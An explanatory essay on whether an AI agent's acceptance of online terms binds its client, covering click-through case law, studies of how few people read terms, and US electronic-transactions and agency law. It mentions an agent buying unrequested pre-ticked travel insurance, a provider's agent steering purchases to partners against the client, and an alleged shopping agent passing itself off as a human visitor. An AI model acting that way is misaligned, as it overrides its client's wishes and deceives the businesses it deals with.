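# AI agents that accept terms of service and contracts for a client

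## Why are people bound by online terms they have not read?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks such as browsing, filling in forms and buying things. When it opens an account or pays for something, it usually has to accept standard terms, which a business writes in advance and offers to everyone without negotiation. These include terms of service, booking conditions, software licences and privacy policies. The person or firm that sends the agent out is its client, and the business that wrote the terms is the drafter. "Agent" is a computing term here. In law, an agent is a person with power to bind somebody else, and calling a program an agent does not give it that power.

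An agent can have to accept terms many times during one errand. Suppose a client tells her agent to book two nights in a Lisbon hotel for under €300. The agent opens a travel site that she has never used and goes through these steps.

1. A banner asks about cookies. The agent presses "Accept all", and the site may now share the client's browsing data with advertisers.
2. The site wants an account. The agent enters her name and email address and presses "Create account". Small type under the button adds that anyone who creates an account agrees to the Terms of Service and Privacy Policy.
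3. The agent picks the cheapest room, €268, with "non-refundable" next to the price.
4. On the payment page a box for travel insurance, €19, already has a tick in it. The agent leaves it there. An outside insurer sells the policy, on terms of its own.
5. Under the card details is an empty box beside the words "I accept the booking conditions". The site will not go on without a tick, so the agent ticks it and presses "Book now".
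6. At the foot of every page, next to the company's address, is a line to the effect that using the site means accepting its terms.

The client asked for a room, and along with it she now has an account, an insurance policy, several sets of terms and quite possibly a clause that sends any dispute to private arbitration instead of a court. Whether the law treats the agent's clicks as hers is a separate question, which rests on the older one of what those clicks would commit her to if she had made them herself.

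### Assent as the other side sees it

To decide whether someone agreed to a contract, courts look at what their words and conduct conveyed to the other side, not what they privately thought. Lawyers call this the objective theory of assent. The standard American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a farm owner wrote out a sale of his land on the back of a restaurant bill. He said he was joking, but the buyer reasonably took it seriously, and the court made the owner sell.

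Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges rely on heavily, conduct counts as assent only if the person intends the act and knows, or has reason to know, that the other party may infer agreement from it. Courts still start from this rule in cases about websites, such as the Southern District of California's *Cody v. Jill Acquisition LLC* (2025). The person must intend to press the button but doesn't need to know the terms she is accepting.

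This leads to what textbooks call the duty to read. A person who signs a document cannot escape its terms later by pleading that she never read them, although she has no actual obligation to read them. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette vending machine that turned out not to work properly. The form, in very small print on brown paper, excluded every warranty that the law would otherwise have implied. She lost because she had signed the form and nobody had tricked her into signing it.

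The drafter of the terms has more to prove when the other party has not signed them. Customers do not sign cloakroom tickets, so in *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877) the English Court of Appeal asked whether the railway had done enough to give ordinary customers notice that the ticket carried conditions. A click falls between a signature and a ticket, and much of the law of online terms involves deciding which of the two the button on each web page more closely resembles.

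American courts came to this question through boxed software. *Consumer and Online Licensing* (Contreras, 2022) begins its account in the 1980s, when software firms wanted a licence agreement with every buyer but had no practical way to collect signatures. They put a printed licence under the plastic wrapping, and the buyer accepted it by tearing the package open. The leading case is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer edition of a telephone-directory database for about $150 and resold the data over the web, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. The licence was inside the box, but Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced it because there was a notice of it on the box, the program displayed it on screen and would not proceed until the user indicated acceptance, and Zeidenberg could have returned the product for a refund.

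### Clickwrap, sign-in wrap and browsewrap

Judges classify online terms by what the user has to do, using names borrowed from shrink-wrap packaging. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recently defined them in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). In a clickwrap, the user ticks a box or presses a button explicitly marked "I agree", such as the box beside a hotel's booking conditions. Courts routinely enforce these. A stricter version, the scrollwrap, makes the user scroll through the whole text first. In a browsewrap, the terms purport to bind anyone who uses the site, as with a line in a hotel site's footer. Courts consistently decline to enforce these terms against people who did not know of them. A sign-in wrap falls between clickwrap and browsewrap. The user presses a button with another purpose, such as "Create account" or "Place order", and a nearby sentence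 makes that press an acceptance of linked terms as well.

A ticked box is nearly conclusive evidence that the user agreed. In *M.M. v. VGW* (2026), a Massachusetts federal court sent a customer of two online gambling platforms to arbitration because both had made him tick a box (National Law Review, *District Courts in the First Circuit Issue Notable Early 2026 Arbitration Decisions*, 2026). In *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (2026), an Indiana federal court also sent to arbitration the victim of a cryptocurrency scam, who had accepted the terms on the screen of a Bitcoin cash machine before completing the transactions. The law firm Proskauer concludes that the rules for websites also apply to kiosks.

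But ticking a box does not make a defective clause enforceable. In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* (TOS is short for terms of service), the law professor Eric Goldman describes *Trimble v. Entrata* (2026), in which tenants had to tick a box before they could pay their rent online. Nobody disputed that they had agreed. The appeals court still refused to enforce the arbitration clause, because the drafter could change the terms at will and without notice, so its own promise to arbitrate did not commit it to anything.

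Most disputes are over sign-in wraps. In the Ninth Circuit, a user without actual knowledge of a sign-in wrap's terms is bound only if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user then took some action, such as a click, that unambiguously showed assent. The drafter has the burden of proof.

To decide whether a user had notice of the terms, judges ask whether a "reasonably prudent Internet user" would have seen the sentence about them and recognised the link. They consider type size, colour, clutter, distance from the button and the kind of transaction, on the theory that people expect a continuing relationship with rules when they open an account but not when they buy a pair of socks. The test for assent is more mechanical and requires the page to tell the user that this particular click counts as agreement. In November 2025 the retailer Maggy London lost a motion to compel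 arbitration only because it failed the assent test. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *California Federal Court Denies Motion to Compel Arbitration* (2025), the judge accepted that a shopper would have seen the legible, underlined, light-blue link to the terms directly under the "Pay now" button, but no sentence on the checkout page told her that paying meant agreeing to them.

### Screens that passed and screens that failed

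The first important case that a drafter lost was *Specht v. Netscape* (2002). Visitors to Netscape's site pressed a "Download" button to get a free program called SmartDownload. An invitation to review and agree to the licence was below the button, visible only to those who scrolled down. The federal appeals court in New York held that a reasonable person would not have looked for it, so the arbitration clause in the licence did not apply. Fifteen years later, in *Meyer v. Uber*, the same court enforced Uber's terms. The phone screen on which Spencer Meyer signed up had only fields for his card details, buttons to register, and a plainly visible warning that by creating an account he agreed to the terms of service and privacy policy, with the link underlined and in blue.

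*Chabolla* is harder, and it has set the tone since. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial month of gym classes from ClassPass in January 2020, at $39 for the first month and $79 a month afterwards. Three screens on her way to paying mentioned terms:

- On the first she entered an email address and pressed "Continue". A line of small grey type made that an agreement to the terms, but it was underneath a second button, for signing up with Facebook, where somebody using email had no reason to look.
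- The second had a better-placed line: "By signing up you agree to our Terms of Use and Privacy Policy." Its only button, however, was again "Continue", and nothing explained that continuing was signing up.
- On the third, the wording was "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" and the button was "Redeem now", with a question about gift cards just above.

Two of the three judges found no agreement on any of the three screens and declined to find one by combining them. Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting, thought three conspicuous notices and three clicks were more than enough to show agreement.

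In *Cody*, a few months later, the page's design would probably have been enough to bind the buyer. Annette Cody bought a poncho from the clothing retailer J.Jill. Right next to the "Place Order" button, a sentence with a blue, underlined link said that clicking it meant agreeing to the terms, and the judge found the layout close to ones that the Ninth Circuit had approved. But Cody had checked out as a guest, which counted against J.Jill. The judge reasoned that a person buying one garment without an account has little reason to expect a contract with an arbitration clause. Proskauer's *Why a Transaction's Context Matters* (2025) presents the case as a warning to retailers. If an agent's choices count as the client's own, an agent that opens an account when guest checkout is available makes the terms more likely to bind the client.

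The Eleventh Circuit's *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026) arose in Florida, whose courts recognise only clickwrap and browsewrap. Roger Tejon subscribed to a video service by pressing one of two large red buttons. An underlined link to the terms of service appeared beneath them in small grey type on black, the same size and colour as the nearby text about payments and age limits. The majority thought the link was too easy to miss. It also objected that the page did not mention arbitration, although a few words would have been enough. Judge Branch, dissenting, noted that the link was underlined, in the middle of the screen, directly under the buttons and set apart from the block of text below. "A reasonably prudent person would not have missed it," she wrote. Goldman, in *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation*, thinks that other circuits would have classed the page as a sign-in wrap.

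Courts hold people to online terms when the sign-up screen is uncluttered and states explicitly that continuing means agreeing. Gino Wilkins was hurt while riding as a customer in one of Cruise's driverless cars, and he had signed up through the company's phone app. The law firm LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026) describes a sign-up screen with two sentences and a prominent arrow button at the bottom. The first sentence, in bold, stated that by continuing, users agreed to the terms. The second told users to read the terms and linked to them in a contrasting shade. A California appeals court held in July 2026 that this was enough. Wilkins objected that the terms filled about 31 phone screens, with the first warning of arbitration on the third and the clause itself starting on the twelfth. The judges answered that the warning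 was in bold near the beginning, that the clause had a clear heading, and that terms are still accessible if users have to scroll to reach them.

A month later a federal judge in San Jose, Beth Labson Freeman, reached the opposite conclusion about the terms of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A user named Austin Skaggs had sued over privacy, and xAI wanted to move the case to Texas, as its terms provided. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the sign-up page had a black background and four buttons for registering through X, email, Apple or Google. Below them, a line invited existing users to sign in. The sentence about the terms came after a blank space, at the bottom of the page, in grey with white links. Freeman reasoned that a new user would stop at the line for existing users, since it did not apply to him. xAI also claimed that Skaggs agreed to the terms again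 with each message he sent, but on the chat screen the question box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with no underlined link.

The context favoured xAI. Skaggs had opened an account that he did not need and had spent months asking the chatbot about his investments and his health, so the judge thought he should have expected some terms. But xAI still had to put the terms where he would see them, unless he actually knew about them. In two earlier disputes with xAI or its affiliates, the plaintiffs conceded that they had seen the terms, and the courts enforced the clauses.

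Results this sensitive to layout are hard to predict. About a year after *Chabolla*, a court held that another ClassPass customer had agreed to the company's terms, based on a sign-up screen from 2019 and a reactivation screen from 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, compares the process to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) discusses *Tejon* alongside *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, decided the same year, in which a different appeals court held a consumer to an arbitration clause behind a link. In *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025), the subject of Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, a member of the Ninth Circuit panel wrote separately to urge the court to revisit its earlier opinions.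 Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, would drop the "wrap" labels because judges who have picked one still go on to ask about notice and assent. He seems right, at least about sign-in wraps, because *Tejon* was decided under a two-label system but depended on much the same details as the California cases.

Nearly all of these rulings concern clauses about where and how to sue. This is largely because of procedure, since a company that wants arbitration must show at the start of a case that there was an agreement, but the same test would decide whether a cancellation fee applies. In applying it, courts assume a person with ordinary eyesight and limited patience who is looking at a screen.

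### Harsh terms and the red hand

In English courts, how much notice a drafter has to give depends on what the clause does, which is mostly not the case under the American test. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from the machine at an automatic car park. Small print on the ticket referred to conditions displayed inside, one of which excluded liability for injuries to customers. The driver was hurt when he came back for his car, and the Court of Appeal refused to apply the exclusion. Lord Denning held that the conditions came too late, because the contract was complete by the time the machine put out the ticket and a driver cannot bargain with a machine. He also held that a clause so destructive of people's rights needed exceptional notice, such as being "printed in red ink with a red hand pointing to it", or something equally startling.

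In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1987), the Court of Appeal extended the idea from injuries to money, and to dealings between two businesses. A picture library sent an advertising agency 47 photographic transparencies with a delivery note, whose printed conditions included a fee of £5 a day for each transparency kept beyond fourteen days. The agency forgot about them for a couple of weeks and received a bill for £3,783.50. The court held that the fee was not part of the contract, because it was so unusual and the library had done nothing to draw attention to it. The court instead allowed a reasonable charge of £3.50 a week for each transparency.

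The rule that onerous or unusual terms must be fairly brought to the other party's attention also applies online. In *Blu-Sky Solutions v Be Caring* (2021), a care company signed an order for mobile-phone connections that referred to terms on the seller's website. Deep in those terms was a cancellation charge that came to £180,000, and the judge refused to enforce it. Ordinary clauses are easier to enforce. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), a software fault made a National Lottery player's screen appear to show a £1 million win when the system had allotted her £10. The Court of Appeal found nothing onerous or unusual in the relevant rules, which she had clicked to accept, so she received only £10.

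In *ProCD*, Easterbrook looked for a comparable principle in American sales law and found almost none. A few kinds of term, such as a disclaimer of the standard warranty of quality, have to be conspicuous, but he thought the rest could be as inconspicuous as terms on the back of a cruise ticket. The complaint in *Tejon* that the page did not mention arbitration is a small step towards the English position. The difference would matter to the client in Lisbon if the booking conditions contained a €500 charge for arriving after midnight. In California she would very likely be held to have agreed to the charge by ticking the box, and she would have to attack it as unfair under separate rules. An English court could find that the charge was never part of the contract.

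### How many people read

Most claims that nobody reads online terms rest on two studies, which measure different things. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) studied real shoppers, using the browsing records of a large panel of households to follow 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 online software sellers. One or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too soon to have read more than a small part.

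For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a new social network, NameDrop, which did not exist. At normal adult reading speed, its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read and its terms of service about a quarter of an hour. A "quick join" option let users skip the privacy policy, and 74 per cent took it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy. Nobody could skip the terms of service, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had added one clause that let the network share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and another that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three per cent accepted the terms, and 98 per cent missed the clauses.

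Students joining a network at their university's request may well be more trusting than customers about to pay for something, so the 98 per cent figure should not be applied to the general public. The software study does not have this weakness, but it counted page visits, which do not measure understanding. Both studies still suggest that people rarely read online terms, and there is informal evidence for this too. Contreras notes that John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, has admitted to not reading such terms himself.

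In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (2011), Marotta-Wurgler used browsing records from some 47,000 households to compare software sellers whose licences were hard to find with sellers that placed them where buyers would see them. Making licences more prominent made no meaningful difference to how many people read them. So the blue links and well-placed sentences that courts demand tell users that terms exist, but apparently do very little to get anyone to read them.

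### Why hold non-readers to the terms at all?

One answer is that mass commerce could not work otherwise. Easterbrook's examples in *ProCD* were insurance policies, airline tickets and the warranty leaflet in a radio box, all of which reach the buyer after she has paid. He argued that terms are part of the product, like the number of listings in ProCD's phone database, and that competition between sellers protects buyers from bad terms as it does from bad goods. In his view, prices would rise if courts rewrote terms in buyers' favour. The weak point is that a buyer discovers a bad radio by switching it on, but most buyers never encounter the arbitration clause because it matters only if something goes wrong.

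Some economists argue that if enough shoppers compare terms, and a seller cannot tell them from other shoppers, the seller has to offer decent terms to everyone. Bakos and his colleagues tested this "informed minority" argument and concluded that one or two readers per thousand shoppers is far too few for it to work. Reviews and press coverage might discipline sellers even when few shoppers read the terms, but this separate argument works best for clauses that have already caused a scandal.

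Karl Llewellyn, the main drafter of the American sales code, argued in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that a customer who takes a standard form does not agree to each clause individually. She agrees to the few terms she bargained over and to the general type of deal. She also gives a blanket assent to whatever else is on the form, so long as it is not unreasonable or indecent and does not take away the substance of the terms she bargained over. In the hotel booking, the price, the dates and the words "non-refundable" would count as bargained terms. The blanket assent would cover the rest of the booking conditions, but it might well not cover the €500 charge for late arrival.

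Randy Barnett's *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002) defends blanket assent, the idea that people can agree to terms as a whole without reading them. He imagines a man who asks his closest friend to write down what she wants of him and seal it in an envelope, and who promises to do it. The man has made a real promise, although he does not know what is inside. Barnett argues that clicking "I agree" is a similar promise, and that neither promise covers anything radically unexpected. The objection is that the man chose his friend and trusts her, while online terms come from a stranger with an interest in what they say.

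Margaret Jane Radin's *Boilerplate* (2013) is the fullest attack on binding people to terms they have not read. She argues that calling this consent degrades the idea of consent, because the word comes to cover people who did not know they were agreeing to anything. Her political objection, which she calls democratic degradation, is that legislatures give citizens rights, such as access to a court, and firms then use forms to delete those rights for millions of people at once. She would take the worst cases out of contract law and treat the mass deletion of important rights as a wrong for which people can sue.

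Omri Ben-Shahar accepts Radin's facts but rejects most of her conclusions. In *The Myth of the 'Opportunity to Read' in Contract Law* (2009), he argued that it is useless to insist on a chance to read that nobody takes, and that consumers would gain more from ratings or other judgments by people who understand the terms. His reply to Radin, *Regulation Through Boilerplate* (2014), adds that removing the fine print would not produce informed consumers, because general contract law would fill the gaps and shoppers know no more about that law than about the form. They might also pay more for the rights they regained. This is a good answer to the complaint about ignorance but a weaker one to the political complaint, because courts and legislatures, rather than one of the parties, would have made the rules that fill the gaps.

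In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014), Ayres and Schwartz argue that the harm comes from terms that are worse than consumers expect. Consumers do not need to read terms that are roughly what they expect, and experience makes many of their expectations correct. Ayres and Schwartz would therefore have large sellers survey their customers from time to time, find out which terms customers wrongly believe to be better than they are, and print only those terms in a standard warning box. Terms that are worse than customers expect would be unenforceable if left out of the box. The surveys would cost money, and the box would have to stay short, because people stop looking at warnings that are everywhere. On the Lisbon site, the box would leave out the non-refundable rate, which was shown next to the price, but it would have to include the €500 charge unless a survey showed that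 guests already expected it.

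## Does an AI agent's click bind its client?

The American tests for online terms assume that a person looked at a screen and pressed something. In the Lisbon booking, the client typed one sentence and her agent did the rest. Before a court could ask whether the line under "Create account" gave fair notice, it would need a reason to treat the agent's click as hers, a step lawyers call attribution. American statutes have covered part of this step since 1999, and a court would very probably hold the client to properly presented terms that she had to accept to get a room. The insurance policy is a harder case because she never asked for it.

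### What the American statutes settle

The main text on this question is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that every state except New York has adopted. Businesses were already letting computers place and accept orders in the 1990s, and the drafters wanted to prevent anyone from escaping such a contract on the grounds that no human had looked at it.

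UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated tool used to start actions, or to respond to electronic records or performances, independently and at least partly "without review or action by an individual". An "automated transaction" is one that takes place at least partly by electronic means and in which, in the ordinary course, no individual reviews what one or both of the parties do. The official comments give the example of a customer ordering books from a website, which is an automated transaction because the bookseller's machine takes and confirms the order. When a car maker's computer orders parts and a supplier's computer accepts, both sides are automated. An AI agent that books a room on a site with automatic confirmation is in much the same position as the car maker's computer.

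The Massachusetts legislature's *Section 14* provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed "the resulting terms and agreements". A person and an electronic agent can also form one, for instance when the person does something that he is free to refuse and has reason to know will make the agent complete the deal. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms. So the client cannot get out of the Lisbon booking merely by proving that no human read the booking conditions.

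Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The other side may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a password or other security procedure worked. The comment to section 9 gives three examples of purchase orders that are attributable to the buyer. In the first, she types her own name. In the second, her employee types it with her authority. In the third, her computer, which she has programmed to reorder goods according to stock levels, issues the order by itself. An AI agent that fills in its client's name and pays with her card looks most like the third example.

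Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not explain when an action is attributable. New York's own statute does not mention electronic agents, and Proskauer suggests that courts there might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

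These statutes remove an objection to the contract, but they do not supply rules of assent. UETA's introductory note states that the Act is "NOT a general contracting statute" and leaves attribution to other law. The more sensible reading is that a client whose agent clicked is in the same position as if she had clicked herself, so UETA does not cure a sign-up page that would give a human visitor inadequate notice of the terms. The note also states that the Act "makes clear" that the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine". Taken literally, that sentence would make every click binding. That is hard to reconcile with section 14, under which a contract merely "may" be formed this way, and it would leave people worse off for using a machine than for clicking themselves.

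### Programming and use

Someone must still have intended to make the contract, at least as courts judge intention from outward conduct. According to the first official comment to section 14, that intention can come from an earlier stage. When machines make contracts, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". This works well for the car maker because the same firm programs and uses the computer, with the same aim each time. It sets the stock level at which the computer reorders and then leaves the computer running.

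An AI agent's client does hardly any programming. The provider trains or licenses the model, writes its standing instructions and decides when the agent must stop and ask, while the client only types a short request, such as one for a hotel booking. Proskauer points out that their interests may differ. For example, a provider could program its agent to buy from a preferred commercial partner even when that partner's offer is poor value for the client. Proskauer doubts that this would be enough to make the provider responsible for the purchase, but expects larger conflicts of interest to raise harder questions.

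For the hotel site, the client's "use" of the agent has to matter more than the agent's "programming". Under the objective theory of assent, the site may rely on what it could see, which was a name, a card number and a ticked box, not how the provider had built the agent. The client deliberately sent the agent to make a booking, and anyone who has booked a hotel online has reason to know that booking involves accepting the site's conditions. That is enough to infer from her instruction that she intended to accept ordinary booking conditions, just as Llewellyn inferred blanket assent from the signature on a form.

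The argument that intention comes from an agent's programming and use is hard to apply to the insurance. The client did not want it, and unless the provider had some arrangement with the insurer, the provider did not program the agent to buy it. The agent failed to untick a box that the travel site had ticked, so it is difficult to say where an intention to buy the insurance came from.

In another comment, the drafters compared an electronic agent to a tool, whose user is responsible for the results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". They also foresaw, in 1999, that artificial intelligence might produce programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then interpret the definition of electronic agent "accordingly", though the drafters did not say what that would mean for the user. Proskauer treats this as a weak point in the statute, since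 the comparison poorly fits an agent that plans its own steps. A court that dropped the comparison would probably turn to the law about human agents, which could still bind the client. Employees have volition of their own, yet the contracts they make with authority bind their employers.

### Authority and ratification

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of American agency law, a computer program cannot be an agent. Agency arises when one person shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other agrees to do so. Both must be persons, able to hold rights and owe duties. A comment classifies computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other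 instrument.

On the strict tool view, whatever the AI agent clicks is the client's own act. She can't argue that the agent exceeded its authority, because a tool has none, so she needs some other ground in contract law to get out of the deal. A client who sends a human assistant is bound if the assistant had actual or apparent authority, or if she approves the deal afterwards, and usually not otherwise. So if judges applied agency law to AI agents by analogy, clients would sometimes escape terms that would bind them under the tool view.

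A human agent has actual authority to do something when he reasonably believes, from what the client has communicated to him, that she wants him to do it. This authority includes whatever is necessary or incidental to the task. Since it is unclear whether software believes anything, a judge would presumably ask what a sensible assistant would have understood. An assistant told to book a room in Lisbon for under €300 would feel free to accept the booking conditions, because he could not book without them, and to open an account if the site required one. He would probably not buy insurance, even if the room and policy together cost €287, because the client asked only for a room.

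Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a client is bound by an act she never authorised if the other party reasonably believed, because of something she did, that she had authorised it. Giving an AI agent her card and password might count. But a travel company often cannot tell that an AI agent is using its site. It assumes the visitor is the client, and so has no belief about anyone's authority to act for her. The doctrine fits better when agents identify themselves. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a survey of AI shopping agents and American law by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes protocols through which a merchant can learn how far an agent's authority extends. A merchant that receives a €300 limit this way could hardly claim to have believed the agent was authorised to spend €500.

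The belief that an agent has authority must come from the client's conduct, because otherwise anyone could create authority by claiming to have it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* (2026) shows how this applies to standard terms. Three mothers sued IXL, an education company, over the collection of their own and their children's data. IXL had shown its terms to the children's school districts but, as far as the evidence showed, not to the parents. In the terms, the school stated that it had authority to consent, for parents, to the collection of data from children under 13. IXL argued that this made the schools the parents' agents and that the parents had therefore agreed to arbitrate.

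The judges disagreed because, under California law, the party dealing with a supposed agent must prove the agent's authority and cannot do so with the supposed agent's statements alone. The clause was also about data collection, and permission to consent to that would not have included permission to give up the right to sue. The decision is not precedent and concerns schools, but its reasoning would make it harder to rely on terms declaring that any software accepting them has its user's full authority. On the tool view, that declaration would be unnecessary because the click would already be the client's own.

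*Shanahan* also shows how a client can become bound later through ratification, which means approving an act that someone did on the client's behalf without authority. IXL relied on a related section of the California Civil Code, under which a person who voluntarily accepts the benefit of a transaction also consents to its obligations, "so far as the facts are known, or ought to be known". In their complaint, the mothers referred to IXL's terms throughout and stated, in the present tense, that the families used its products. The trial judge thought that using software in a compulsory school curriculum was hardly voluntary. The appeals court held that the parents had to prove that it was not voluntary, and sent the case back. The trial court must now find out, among other things, when each mother learned or should have learned of the terms, whether the version she knew had a similar arbitration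 clause, and whether her child kept using the software afterwards.

Ratification may be a drafter's best argument against clients of AI agents, because clients usually use whatever the agent obtained. Suppose the travel site emails the client a confirmation with the booking conditions attached, and she then stays in the room in Lisbon. She can no longer plausibly claim that the booking was unauthorised. She also cannot keep the room and reject the conditions, because under the Restatement a person must ratify a whole transaction or none of it. The insurance policy is a separate contract with another company. She ratifies it if she makes a claim on it, but not if she cancels it as soon as she notices it.

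### Contracts that another person clicked through

Courts have often considered whether one person's click binds another. *How Powerful is One Click of a Mouse?* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such case, *Consumer Advocacy Group v. Walmart*. An officer of a campaigning organisation bought seaweed snacks, tinned sardines and other goods on Walmart's website. The organisation then sued, alleging that the products lacked the warnings about hazardous chemicals that California requires. To buy the goods, the officer had pressed "Place Order", which according to the site meant agreeing to arbitration. Both sides accepted that he was acting for his employer.

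The California Court of Appeal accepted that Walmart and the organisation might have had an arbitration agreement. But lawsuits of this kind belong to the state, which receives three quarters of any penalty, and the officer was not acting as the state's agent when he shopped. His click could bind only someone he was acting for. The same limit should apply when a person uses an AI agent. If a junior employee has an AI agent open a supplier account in her firm's name, the agent's click should not give her more power to bind the firm than she already had.

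Two rulings on families go further than agency law. In *Garcia v. Roblox* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, parents had set up accounts on the gaming platform, including one for their daughter. A sentence under the "Sign Up" button stated that clicking it meant agreeing to the terms "including the arbitration clause". The parents had plainly agreed. Their daughter was a minor, who can normally cancel her contracts, but the judge held her to the clause as well. Her parents had acted for her benefit, and she had kept playing for months after the family sued.

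In *A.A. v. Roku*, another California federal court required six children under 13 to arbitrate their claims over data that Roku's streaming devices had allegedly collected about them. According to the National Law Review's *CLICK, AGREE, AND YOUR KIDS ARE BOUND* (2026), the children's guardians, not the children, had ticked a box accepting the terms. None of the guardians had opted out of arbitration by written notice within the 30 days the terms allowed. The families argued that parents can bind children in this way only for things like medical care and school activities, but the judge extended the rule to consumer goods.

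The judge in *Garcia* noted that the daughter must have clicked through the terms herself to go on playing, but explained that she was bound because of her relationship with her parents. Both courts relied on equitable estoppel, a fairness doctrine that can hold an outsider to an arbitration clause because of an existing relationship with someone who signed it, such as that of parent and child or principal and agent. Both judges quoted a warning from an older case that people could otherwise dodge online terms "simply by having third parties create accounts and then using them". An AI agent makes that easy, so the warning would appeal to a judge faced with a client who had used an account for a year and then disowned the sign-up.

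The comparison is limited, however, because the guardians in *Roku* were contracting parties themselves, and the only question was whether the contract also bound their children. An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, so if its click does not bind the client, the drafter usually has no contract with anyone. This is another reason to expect courts to be reluctant to rule that clients are not bound.

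A drafter must also prove that the click came from the client or from someone or something acting for her. In *Horton v. LeafFilter*, the gutter company LeafFilter wanted to arbitrate with Lucas Horton, a Texan who had sued it under telemarketing law. The form on its website took users through several screens that mentioned the terms of use, but Horton swore that he had never visited the site. The National Law Review's *ARBITRATION DENIED* (2026) reports that the court was not persuaded that he, or even a device of his, had used it, and refused to order arbitration. In an earlier order, *Horton v. LeafFilter North LLC* (2025), the same court had explained that when someone denies that any agreement exists, judges must settle that point first.

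Rocket Mortgage had a similar problem with a web form that gave the name "Testq Testing". TCPAWorld's *NO FORM, NO FORUM* (2026) reports that the plaintiff, Dobronski, traced the form's network address to an animal shelter in Ann Arbor and swore that neither he nor anyone acting for him had sent it. Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2026) describes a July 2026 Louisiana case in which a contractor lost its motion to compel arbitration. The contractor had relied on an electronic signature in the name of the plaintiff's husband, who had died before the house damage at issue.

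This argument fails for people who admit using a site. The parents in *Garcia* complained that Roblox's records never tied a click to a named person. The judge called the point "wholly unpersuasive", because their own complaint described how they had set up the accounts. A client whose AI agent opened an account could truthfully swear that she had never visited the site. But Dobronski also swore that nobody had acted for him, which she could not truthfully say if a court counts software as somebody. The network address might not help the drafter much, because an agent that runs on its provider's computers may leave the provider's address instead of the client's.

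### The missing ruling

All of these cases involve human clicks. Lawyers who write about AI shopping agents cite no decision on whether an agent's acceptance of standard terms bound its client. As of October 2026 the question appears to be undecided, although an obscure trial-court order could easily have escaped notice. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about access to Amazon's site and does not raise the question directly. Rida (2025) reports in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that Amazon alleges Perplexity's Comet agent improperly entered customers' accounts and passed itself off as a human visitor.

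Most commentators expect clients to be bound. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks shopping agents can "probably" make binding purchases for their users, subject to UETA's section 10, which lets individuals undo some errors. The law firm FBT Gibbons predicts that judges will apply familiar doctrine, and it separates the problem into questions of identity, authority and assent. A drafter who has shown whose agent it was and what it was allowed to do must still show what counted as acceptance, when it happened and which terms it covered.

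The delay between a client's instruction and her agent's click could make it hard to decide which one was her acceptance. A client might tell her agent in March to buy a flight whenever the fare drops below €200, and the agent might find one in June from an airline she has never heard of. If her instruction was the acceptance, she accepted terms that nobody had yet selected and that may not yet have existed. The click seems the better choice because it is the only event the airline could have understood as agreement to its terms, but a court would then have to attribute the click to her. FBT Gibbons adds that the more freedom an agent has to choose, the harder it becomes to treat the result as something the client agreed to. One of its examples is a household agent that buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription.

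FBT Gibbons also thinks that clients of AI agents might have a better chance of challenging terms as unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. American courts usually require unfairness both in the terms and in how the contract was made. Drafters often answer the second complaint by saying that the customer had a chance to read the terms, but a client whose agent went through the checkout never visited the page.

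A drafter might reply by pointing to *Garcia*. The family argued that dense legal links put a child at a particular disadvantage. The judge found this irrelevant because the daughter was bound through her parents, who had received clear notice. By the same logic, a court might consider only what the agent was shown. But the parents in *Garcia* were adults who could be expected to look after their daughter's interests. Whether software's chance to read the terms should count as the client's depends on what it means for an agent to have notice, and on the rule of imputed knowledge, under which the law treats one actor's knowledge as another's.

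### Rules outside the United States

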